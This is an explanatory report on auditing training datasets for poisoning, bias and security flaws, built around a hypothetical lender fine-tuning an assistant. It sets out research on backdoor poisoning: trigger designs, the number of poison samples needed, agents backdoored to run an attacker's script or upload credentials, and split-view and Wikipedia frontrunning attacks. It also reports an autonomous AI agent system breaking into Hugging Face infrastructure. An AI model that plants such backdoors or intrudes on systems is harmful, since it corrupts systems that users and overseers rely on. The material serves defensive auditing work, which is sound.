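# Auditing AI training data for poisoning, bias and security flaws, and who should do it

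## What can be wrong with a training dataset

A training-data audit is a planned check of a dataset, and of a model trained on it, for poisoning, bias and security flaws. It ends with a recorded decision about whether the organisation may use the data. An organisation needs an audit whenever it trains an AI model or adapts one that somebody else built, because a model learns its behaviour from its training data, including the data's faults.

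### How a model learns from records

A language model is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. No programmer writes rules for it. During training, software gives the model the beginning of a text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model trained on enough 19th-century romantic verse can recognise new poems in that style and write its own. Faults in the examples enter the model in the same way, so a reviewer cannot trace them to a line of code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, considers this the central security problem, because whoever can change the data can change the system's logic.

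Each item in a dataset is a record, and its form depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. A pretraining record is a document, such as a web page or a file of code. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a much smaller dataset to change what it does, and a typical record is a question with the answer the model should give. A preference record is a pair of responses, marked to show which one the model should favour. In reinforcement learning, a record is a task, and the model receives a score for its attempt. A programming task may come with tests that a correct solution must pass; if the tests are faulty, the training rewards faulty solutions.

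Developers commonly use all four. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, has a chapter or section for each and also describes a "midtraining" stage at the end of pretraining. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) still describes current systems as a combination of these methods.

Pretraining datasets are far larger than fine-tuning datasets. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) collects developers' disclosures about some older models, including that Meta pretrained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens and that OpenAI used about 50,000 programming problems for the supervised stage of Codex, an early model for writing code. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 11,000 years without sleep to read the Llama 2 text. Reading 50,000 short records at a minute each would take about five months of office hours. An organisation that fine-tunes a model can therefore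 read every record in its data, which the developer of the original model cannot do, although even a careful reader would miss some poisoned records.

A hypothetical lender fine-tunes an existing model on 50,000 question-and-answer records to build an assistant that answers customers' questions about loans and helps staff write database queries. Some records come from old support conversations, some come from a public collection on the web, and contractors wrote the rest. The dataset could contain poisoned records, bias or security flaws.

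### Poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training records to change how the resulting model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for the vocabulary. NIST intends to update it as the field develops, but in mid-November 2026 its website still listed the March 2025 edition as the final version.

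The taxonomy sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal. An availability attack makes the whole model worse until people stop using it. In 2008 researchers did this to a spam filter by writing spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail. Once the filter had trained on this spam, it began to block legitimate messages too. Damage on that scale shows up in any routine accuracy test.

A targeted attack is much harder to notice because it changes the output for only a few chosen inputs. Someone who wanted to hurt the lender might add a handful of records with the wrong early-repayment fee for one product. The assistant would still answer other questions correctly, and its average score would barely change.

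In a backdoor attack, the poisoned behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger. The first example, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some images in a labelled set, changed the labels on those images to a chosen class, and trained a classifier on the whole set. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, so it assigned any image with the patch to it. In a language model the trigger can be a word, a phrase or a topic. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoned preference data trained a model to give harmful answers to any request containing a secret word. As few as 250 malicious documents can be enough for a backdoor attack.

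A clean-label record is a poisoned record that looks correct, unlike a photograph of a dog with the label "cat". The term comes from settings where the attacker can supply examples but has no control over their labels. For instance, anyone can send a suspicious file to a malware-scanning service, but the service decides whether to label it malware. For question-and-answer data, the nearest equivalent is a record whose answer a reviewer would accept, but some detail of its wording carries the pattern that the attacker wants the model to learn. Clean-label poisoning is a method that can serve any of the three aims above, but it usually takes more poisoned records to get the same effect.

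There are few documented cases of data poisoning outside the laboratory. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after less than a day of contact with Twitter users. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour, and someone uploaded many near-copies of one ransomware family to the malware service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from whatever strangers sent them, whereas the lender's staff assemble a dataset once and can check it before training. Still, the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because a working backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses its trigger.

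Attackers can also tamper with the model itself, which is called model poisoning, and an audit of the training records alone will miss it. Researchers have found that backdoors in a pretrained model can survive later fine-tuning and even safety training. If the lender's 50,000 records were all clean, its assistant could still carry a backdoor from the model it started with.

### Bias

Bias is a systematic skew in the data or in the model's output. The word has two senses, and people can argue about bias without noticing that they mean different things by it.

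Statistical bias is a departure from the true distribution. The lender's support conversations come from customers who wrote in, so they leave out customers who prefer the telephone and the questions those customers tend to ask. Duplicates have a similar effect. If one template complaint appears 3,000 times among the 50,000 records, it makes up 6% of the training data, whatever its share of real enquiries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list duplicates as a separate risk and note that near-copies, which differ slightly in formatting or spelling, are harder to find than exact ones.

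Social bias is a skew against a group of people. It often accompanies statistical bias, as when a dataset contains too few examples from a group for the model to serve it well. But a dataset can be statistically faithful and still socially biased. Suppose the lender's staff used to turn down applicants from one district more often than equally creditworthy applicants elsewhere. Exact records of those decisions are an accurate sample of what the lender did, and a model trained on them will learn to do the same. The joint guidance uses a definition under which a biased system "exhibits systematically inaccurate behavior". An auditor who applied it by comparing the model with the lender's past decisions would find nothing inaccurate.

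### Security flaws

A security flaw is anything in a dataset that can harm systems, leak secrets or teach the model insecure behaviour. A check for one of these problems will usually miss the others.

A dataset file can contain malicious code that runs when the file is opened. Python's pickle format, long common in machine learning, allows this. A malicious pickle file in the lender's public download could take over a data scientist's computer before training began.

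Records can also contain sensitive information, such as passwords, access keys for internal systems, and customers' names and account numbers. Models memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker who can query the finished model may be able to extract them. Sometimes just revealing that a person's record was in the dataset does harm. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

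Training data can also teach a model bad habits. The lender's programming records might include a database query that pastes whatever a customer types straight into the command. This allows SQL injection, in which an outsider types in commands and the database runs them. The file is safe to open and the record contains no secret, but an assistant trained on a few hundred such queries will tend to write more of them, and the lender's staff will use them.

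### Attack or accident

That query could have come from an attacker or from a careless tutorial written ten years ago, and the record would look the same in either case. Data poisoning is intentional, unlike accidental contamination, in which harmful or wrong records get into a dataset without anyone meaning them to. A commentary on Nigerian law on the legal site Mondaq advises organisations to reserve the word "poisoning" for deliberate manipulation, because the investigation, the legal analysis and the remedy all differ between the two.

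The data may not show whether a flaw is deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical result that nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. An attack can also look like one of the other defects. The Mondaq commentary describes a loan-scoring model that rejects applicants from certain regions because an attacker altered its training data while leaving the labels intact. To a bias auditor, this would look like ordinary social bias.

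For systems already in use, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest that a slow decline in performance probably means real-world data has drifted away from the training data, while an abrupt change may mean someone is interfering. This rule of thumb is useful for detecting availability attacks, but a backdoor causes neither pattern until the attacker triggers it, so steady performance is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the data.

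Investigators respond differently depending on whether the bad records came from an accident or an attack. After an accident, they look for the process that let the records in, perhaps a conversion script that dropped the word "not" or a contractor who misread the instructions. They fix it and find the other records that went through the same process, which are likely to have the same fault. After an attack, they have to consider that whoever planted the records may have planted others that look different, may still have access to the storage system, and may have supplied data to other projects. They have to preserve evidence, check access logs, and sometimes notify a regulator or the police.

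NIST is considering a similar split in its general advice on security incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (November 2026), one part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Auditors who find a bad record seldom know at first which part would apply. Saving an untouched copy of the dataset and its logs before anyone deletes anything takes little effort, and the evidence may be unrecoverable after a clean-up.

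### Security staff and data scientists

Two professions have most of the relevant knowledge. Security staff, usually under a chief information security officer, protect an organisation's systems against attackers. They control who can read and change files, scan for malware and leaked passwords, keep logs, and investigate break-ins. They habitually ask who could have caused a problem and what else that person could reach. Data scientists, here including machine-learning engineers, assemble datasets and train and evaluate models. They know where the labels came from, what a normal record looks like, and how the model's errors vary across kinds of input. When a model gives odd answers, they tend to suspect noise, a bad sample or a bug, and they are usually right.

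Security staff and data scientists can each do their usual work well and still pass a defective dataset. Security staff could establish that nobody had altered the lender's files since they arrived and that no file contained malware. Those checks would not reveal the district whose applicants the old staff turned away, or a public collection that was poisoned before the lender downloaded it. Data scientists could hold back a tenth of the records, test the model on them and report excellent accuracy. That test would miss a backdoor if the trigger never came up in those records, and it would not reveal that a departed contractor still had permission to edit the files. Finding poisoning most clearly takes both groups, since the evidence may lie partly in access logs and partly in the statistics of the records.

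Differences in vocabulary also make audits harder. Security specialists say "confidentiality" where researchers who study attacks on AI say "privacy", as Vassilev and colleagues note. Their taxonomy leaves out conventional cyberattacks and flaws that cause failures without an adversary. An auditor who used it alone would have good definitions of poisoning, but little on malicious files and nothing on datasets that are skewed but not attacked. So an audit needs both groups, whoever is accountable for the result.

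An audit follows a fixed order. The auditors first decide which dataset and model to examine, which threats to check for, and how many bad records they are prepared to miss. They then trace where the records came from and who has changed them since. Before anyone opens the data for ordinary work, they scan the files for malicious code and the contents for secrets and insecure examples. They search the records for signs of poisoning, then train a model on the dataset, test how it behaves, and trace any suspicious behaviour to the records that may have caused it. For comparison, they may train a clean control, a model trained the same way without the suspect records. They also measure bias in the data and in the model's answers. Finally, they remove, repair or accept the faulty records, and a named person either signs off the dataset for training or refuses to.

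## Setting the scope and the error rates

Auditors start by listing every dataset that will go into the training run, the source of each one, the existing model the run starts from, and the scripts that convert or clean the data. Of the lender's 50,000 fine-tuning records, 30,000 are transcripts of its own support conversations, 12,000 come from an annotation vendor (a company that pays people to write or label training data), and 8,000 come from a public dataset.

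Beside each entry, the auditors note who could have altered it and what that person would gain. Security staff call this a threat model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners place threat modelling in the planning stage, before anyone collects data. The lender can still do it after the records arrive, but by then it has less say over things like who at the vendor could edit the files.

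### Who could have altered each source

NIST describes attackers by their goals, what they control and how much they know about the system. Control is the most useful of these for ranking sources, because some attackers can write a whole record and others only part of one. In the lender's transcripts, customers write the questions and staff write the answers, so a hostile customer could plant only clean-label records, whose answers look correct. Workers at the vendor and contributors to the public dataset write both the question and the answer. Employees who can edit the stored transcripts could also change both, but they are few and the firm knows their names.

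A broker might want the assistant to steer customers towards certain loans. A thief might want it to write a query that returns every customer's account number whenever a particular phrase comes up. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker needs control over the input to the finished model as well as the training data, since somebody has to supply the trigger. But the attacker does not have to supply it in person, so a vendor worker who will never touch the assistant stays on the lender's list. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used file paths containing a particular company's name, which turned up in the victim's own requests. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, used the date, so that their model behaved properly until a chosen year.

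The hard part of poisoning public data is getting the text in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds that an attempt to post a poisoned comment on a random web page puts it into training data. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages sampled from a large public web crawl. In simulations, about 72% of inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. Each attempt therefore has a 0.13% chance of success. To insert 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting makes feasible. A collection of 8,000 questions and answers is an easier target if it accepts submissions directly, although the attacker could not know that this lender would download it.

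The lender therefore ranks the vendor first, because its workers write entire records and may know what the records are for. The public dataset comes second and the firm's own transcripts third. This ranking is a guess, so the lower-ranked sources still get some checking.

### How many poisoned records do harm

Before choosing checks, the auditors need to know how many poisoned records they can safely miss. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned records whatever the size of the dataset. Until recently, most research expressed poisoning as a percentage of the data, which suggested that large datasets were safer because an attacker would need more material.

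The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). Models of each size trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The two smaller sizes also had versions trained on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. That made 24 combinations, each trained three times to allow for chance.

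Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a short trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of its output. The output was visibly degraded once perplexity rose by 50.

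The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training tokens. A rule that tolerated 0.1% bad data would have allowed several hundred times that amount.

The lender is fine-tuning, so the paper's fine-tuning experiments are closer to its case. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The attack needed almost the same number of poisoned records whether the dataset held 1,000 records or 100,000. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. When the trigger was meant to make GPT-3.5-turbo reply in German, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned records in datasets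 of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The number needed did depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each record moves the weights. On 1,000 records, the highest setting reduced the number needed from 90 to 20.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that are easy to teach and measure. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the work, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The backdoors could also be weakened. Further training on clean text slowly eroded the German one, and when the researchers put all the poisoned fine-tuning records at the start, enough clean records afterwards removed the effect almost entirely. A hundred examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, but a defender would have to know the hidden behaviour to write them.

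Later work suggests that more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned examples to teach. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to include, among its legitimate commands, one that uploaded the user's credentials. Across 161 training runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found. But no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The clean data ranged only from about 800 to 3,200 examples, so the result is weaker evidence about a dataset of 50,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random starting point had success rates between 23% and 99.7%, and the training statistics did not reveal the difference.

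Hu and colleagues tested a similar attack on pretraining data. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, about half a million documents, to make an agent (a model that runs commands on a computer) download and run an attacker's script. With the company-name trigger, the agent ran the script in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare-string trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%, based on a single training run.

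The evidence on whether backdoors fade with later training is also mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse gave an attack more than 90% success, and that clean preference training afterwards switched the backdoor off. In Hu and colleagues' agent, clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning left the backdoor at full strength, so an auditor should not count on later training to disable a backdoor that the audit missed.

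Theory partly explains why so little poison can be enough. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out exactly how a single artificial neuron behaves when a fraction π of one class of its training data is poisoned with a trigger of strength α. If the neuron can only weight features fixed in advance, the strength needed scales as π to the power −1/2, so an attacker who cuts the poisoned share a hundredfold needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn its own features, as modern networks do, the power is −1/4 and the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. The share still matters a little in this model, so the model does not fully explain why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant.

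The success of poisoning can depend on the percentage of poisoned records, not just their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a liking for a person, religion or country in ordinary-looking answers, and found that 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

### How many records to read

Suppose that someone at the vendor poisoned 250 of its 12,000 records and that the rest of the lender's data is clean. The lender asks a reviewer to read some records chosen at random. Let *p* be the poisoned share of the records, *s* the chance that the reviewer recognises a poisoned record on reading it, and *n* the number of records read. A given record is both poisoned and recognised with probability *ps*, so the reviewer gets past it without finding anything with probability 1 − *ps*. The chance of getting past all *n* is (1 − *ps*)^*n*,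 and the chance of finding at least one poisoned record is

1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

Over the whole dataset *p* is 250/50,000, or 0.5%. Within the vendor's records it is 250/12,000, or about 2.1%. For a sample of 600 records, about ten hours' reading at a minute each, the chances are:

| Chance of recognising a poisoned record (*s*) | 600 from all 50,000 | 600 from the vendor's 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
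| 100% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 14% | about 46.5% |

A reviewer is unlikely to catch every poisoned record, because a competent attacker writes records that look normal. The bottom row is a more realistic estimate for a reviewer with no special preparation. Concentrating the review on the riskiest source more than triples the chance of detection in that row, at no extra cost.

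Using all 600 readings on the vendor's data would be a mistake, though, because they would miss any poison in the public dataset. With 400 readings for the vendor and 100 for each of the other sources, a reviewer who recognises half of the poisoned records they read still has a 98.5% chance of detecting the poisoning if the 250 poisoned records are in the vendor's data, and a 79% chance if they are in the public dataset.

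Only the product of *p* and *s* appears in the formula, so doubling the reviewer's skill helps as much as doubling the sample. To reach a 95% chance over the whole dataset, a reviewer with *s* at 5% would need to read about 12,000 records, and one with *s* at 50% about 1,200. A second, equally unskilled reviewer gains no more by rereading the same 600 records than by reading 600 new ones. Rereading is useful mainly when the second reviewer can notice things that the first cannot.

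The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises each poisoned record independently of the others, which can overstate the chance of detection. Poisoned records from one attacker usually share a pattern, so a reviewer who misses one may miss them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reviewer knows what to look for and so recognises half of the poisoned records, and a 90% chance that the reviewer would recognise none. The average *s* is still 5%, but the chance of finding any poisoned records is at most 10%, however many records the reviewer reads.

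### What a filter's flags are worth

Software can check every record, not just a sample. A filter that flags bad records has two error rates that matter. Its detection rate is the share of bad records it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good records it wrongly flags. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate sounds accurate.

When run on the lender's 50,000 records, it flags 225 of the 250 poisoned ones and 5% of the 49,750 good ones, or about 2,490. Only about 8% of the flagged records are poisoned, because good records outnumber poisoned ones 199 to 1. Running it on the vendor's records alone reduces false alarms to about 590 and raises that share to 28%.

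An 8% hit rate is a great help to a human reviewer, because only 0.5% of the whole dataset is poisoned. A reviewer with *s* at 5% who reads 600 flagged records has about a 92% chance of recognising at least one poisoned record, against 14% for 600 records chosen at random. Reading all 2,700 or so flagged records would take a little over a week.

In pretraining data, a much smaller share of the flags is right. If the same 250 poisoned documents are among 10 million, the filter flags the same 225 along with about 500,000 good documents, so roughly one flag in 2,200 is right. Checking them all at a minute each would take one person more than four working years. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one good document in 44,000.

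A developer with 10 million documents would probably delete everything the filter flagged and accept losing 5% of the data. The lender could do the same, but if the filter tends to flag unusual phrasing, it will remove a larger share of the messages from customers who write English as a second language, and the cleaned dataset will represent them less well.

Deletion would also leave 25 poisoned records, fewer than the 50 to 90 in the German-reply experiment but more than the 20 that were enough at the highest learning rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost every poisoned document to stop this kind of attack.

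### Fixing the pass mark

The auditors should write down what counts as a pass before anyone looks at the records. A reviewer who has just read 2,700 flags, most of them false, will be tempted to decide that the few doubtful ones do not matter.

A usable pass mark for poisoning gives a number of bad records and a probability. The lender might require that if anyone had planted 50 poisoned records in the vendor's data, the audit would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. Fifty is the low end of what the German-reply attack needed, and a firm training at a high learning rate should choose a lower number. A reviewer who recognises half of poisoned records would need to read about 1,400 records to meet this standard, which takes three days. If the reviewer recognises 5% of them (*s* = 5%), even reading all 12,000 records gives only a 92% chance, so the lender would need a better reviewer,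 a filter or both.

None of this works unless the lender knows *s*, which it can measure. Someone outside the review team writes 100 poisoned records, hides them among the real ones and counts how many the reviewer reports. If the reviewer finds five, *s* is probably between 2% and 11%. Whoever adds the records must keep a list so that they can be removed before training. The test covers only the kinds of poison its author thought of, so the result is an upper estimate of *s* for an attacker who thinks of kinds that are harder to detect.

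A reviewer's *s* will differ for each kind of defect. A loan officer would notice a wrong early-repayment fee at once but miss a database query open to SQL injection, while a security engineer would probably do the reverse. The lender should therefore match reviewers to the threats in its threat model and measure each reviewer's *s* on the defects they are assigned to find.

Other defects need their own limits. For malicious files and working passwords, the limit is zero, since one is enough to do damage. For bias, the auditors choose in advance which groups of customers to compare and how large a difference in the assistant's answers they will accept. The plan should also specify what happens after a discovery. If a reviewer confirms one deliberately poisoned record from the vendor, all 12,000 records should stay out of training until someone has investigated.

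## Tracing where the records came from

Once the auditors have agreed on the scope and the pass marks, they write down who made each source, how it reached the lender and what people have done to it since. If they later find a bad record, they can use this history to work out which others came the same way. They should write the history before anyone merges the files, because a merged file of 50,000 records may no longer show which ones the vendor supplied.

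### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record has the same fields for every source. Some laws also require parts of it. For the vendor's 12,000 records it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Vendor's workers wrote the questions and answers from the lender's instructions, version 3 | Text copied from a website would have a different origin |
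| Date | Writing from 2 March to 17 April, delivery on 20 April | Auditors can compare it with the dates of a break-in |
| Licence | Contract gives the lender all rights | Settles whether the lender may train on the data |
| Collector | Vendor's project manager, by name, and any subcontractor | Someone to question |
| Annotators | 40 workers, by number, with the writer and checker of each record | Groups records by the person who wrote them |
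| Transformations | Every script, its version, who ran it, and the record count before and after | Exposes unexplained changes |
| Version | Vendor data 1.0 | Distinguishes this file from later corrections |
| Hash | A code computed from the file | Exposes tampering |

Vendors may be reluctant to hand over worker numbers, which can be pseudonymous, but having the numbers saves reviewers a great deal of time. Suppose a reviewer confirms that worker 17 wrote a poisoned record. If the 40 workers wrote equal shares of the 12,000 records, worker 17 wrote 300, which take five hours to read. Without the numbers, the reviewer would have to read all 12,000, which would take 200 hours.

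An auditor can also check the record counts. The vendor delivered 12,600 records, one script removed 350 duplicates, and another removed 250 in the wrong format, which leaves 12,000. If the final count were different, somebody would have changed the data without recording it.

If a field is unknown, the auditors should write "unknown" and read more records from that source. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners treat missing metadata (information that describes the data) as a security risk in itself, and advise organisations to protect metadata from tampering.

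### Hashes, signatures and the log

A hash is a code that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a code of 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one comma in the vendor's file would change the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

The vendor should compute the hash of the finished file and send it separately from the data, because an attacker who could replace the file in transit could also replace a hash that came with it. The lender's staff compute the hash again when the file arrives. If the hashes match, they have the file that the vendor sent. The file's hash can show only that something changed, so they should also hash each record to find where. Hashes for 12,000 records take up less than 400 kilobytes.

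A hash does not show who approved a file, so the lender also needs digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In May 2025 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend signing the original data and having anyone who changes it sign the new version. They also recommend signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

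The same agencies advise organisations to keep a signed provenance database with an append-only log, so that staff can add entries but cannot edit or delete old ones. Such a log can include the hash of the previous entry in each new one. Changing an old entry then breaks the match with every entry after it. A person who controlled the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the lender should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere that person cannot reach.

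For the vendor's records, the log might have four entries before training:

| Entry | Event | Records in the file | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor delivers its file | 12,600 | Vendor |
| 2 | A data scientist removes duplicates | 12,250 | Data scientist |
| 3 | An engineer removes records in the wrong format | 12,000 | Engineer |
| 4 | A data scientist merges the three sources into dataset version 1.0 | 50,000 | Data scientist |

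Each entry also includes the hash of the resulting file and the version of the script. The lender keeps the file from every step, so an auditor can rerun the scripts on the vendor's original delivery and check whether they produce the same 12,000 records.

Just before training, the software computes the hash of the 50,000-record file and compares it with entry 4. If somebody has changed the early-repayment fee in 60 of the stored answers, the hashes won't match and training stops. The record hashes identify the 60 answers, the log contains no signed revision that would explain the changes, and the storage system's access logs may show whose account made them. The agencies similarly recommend that if the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, staff should abort the run and audit the whole database for modifications. The check has to cover the copy that the training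 job reads, or an attacker could change the data between the check and the run.

A data scientist with a valid key could make the same 60 changes, sign and log them, and training would go ahead. The log would at least connect that person to the changes, and a colleague who compared the two versions would see what had changed.

### Assurance from suppliers

All this protects the records from the moment the vendor hashes them. For the period before that, the lender depends on the vendor.

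The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to "strongly consider" requiring suppliers of datasets and models to formally certify that their products are free from known compromised data. A vendor that had never looked for poisoned records could honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only known compromised data. The agencies also say that dataset curators and model developers should ideally describe their filtering methods and give evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. The lender could likewise ask its vendor what share of deliberately planted bad records the vendor's own checks catch.

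The lender needs similar assurances about the model it starts from. The agencies want the model's developer to account for the sources of its training data and to certify that they contained no known compromised data. Without these assurances, the agencies advise caution, and the lender would have to rely more heavily on testing the trained model.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) proposes "Know Your Supplier" checks for AI data, modelled on the checks banks make on customers before doing business with them. An organisation would look into a supplier's ownership, its security measures, whether it has malicious intentions, and how open it is to malicious influence.

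In March 2026 eight agencies published a revised edition of separate guidance on AI supply chains, available in New Zealand from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It is more specific about contracts than the 2025 guidance. The agencies suggest that contracts restrict what a supplier may do with the customer's data, grant the customer audit rights, and set out each party's responsibilities. Suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. Customers should also require an AI bill of materials, which lists the components of an AI system, including its training data.

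The revision also has a new section on quarantine, according to the list of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Outside data should go first to a dedicated, isolated system, where automated tools scan it for malicious content and signs of poisoning. Staff should move it to internal systems only after it passes. The lender would therefore hash the vendor's file in quarantine, before anyone scans or converts it.

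An incident in 2026 shows why the contract should cover more than the vendor's workers. Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting applications to AI services. A hacking group had planted code in the library to steal passwords and other credentials. The malicious code lasted only hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected.

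A different group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. Reports that the stolen data included customers' training datasets were unconfirmed, according to Nolan. By late April, the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor disputes the claims. Meta paused its work with the company, and by July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, as Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

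None of these reports describes anyone altering training records, but an intruder with stolen credentials can sometimes write to a database as well as read it. If the lender's vendor were breached, the lender would want to know which records the vendor held on the affected dates and whether they had changed since. The vendor could answer only if it had hashed them earlier. The contract should require the vendor to hash each record when a worker finishes it, and to store the hashes where the production system cannot overwrite them.

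### Datasets from the web

The lender's other outside source is a public dataset of 8,000 questions and answers. If it comes as a single file, the lender can compare its hash with one that the publisher provides, and keep the file. This is useful even when the host is well run. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public datasets. A user who had saved the hash of an earlier download could check whether that dataset had changed since then, without relying on the company's word.

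Many larger datasets are distributed as links to the data. A collection of several hundred million captioned images may contain only links and captions, so each user downloads the images from the original websites. An image can therefore change between the time the curator sees it and the time a user downloads it a year later. This makes "split-view" poisoning possible, in which an attacker buys an expired domain that the list still links to and puts different images there.

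In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M that is about 41,000 images. The researchers then replaced 1,000 images in a local copy, chosen from addresses that would have cost $1,000 in total, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified the one image they had targeted. Buying addresses can work long after a dataset is published. The researchers bought a few for each of ten datasets and over six months recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images from those addresses. A dataset can also be vulnerable on the day it appears, because collecting it takes so long. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, expired addresses costing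 less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images.

Curators can prevent this by publishing a hash of each image, so that the downloading software can discard any image that does not match. However, websites often resize or recompress images for innocent reasons, which changes the hash. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset were still online. A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million of those (62%) because they no longer matched their original hashes. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but attackers can make a different image that still matches.

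Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets that copy a changing website at regular intervals. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot can enter the copy and stay there after they revert it on the live site, an attack called frontrunning. English Wikipedia produced its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs copied the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could usually use the previous snapshot to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when a program would copy a given article. About a third of reversions took more than an hour.

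They combined these timings to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits to test this, and acknowledged that editing limits and account bans would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Snapshot timing is easier to predict in smaller editions.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. The researchers estimated that this would protect 89.5% of them from a malicious edit if volunteers took 2.5 hours to find it. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made during that day. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks correct to the editors.

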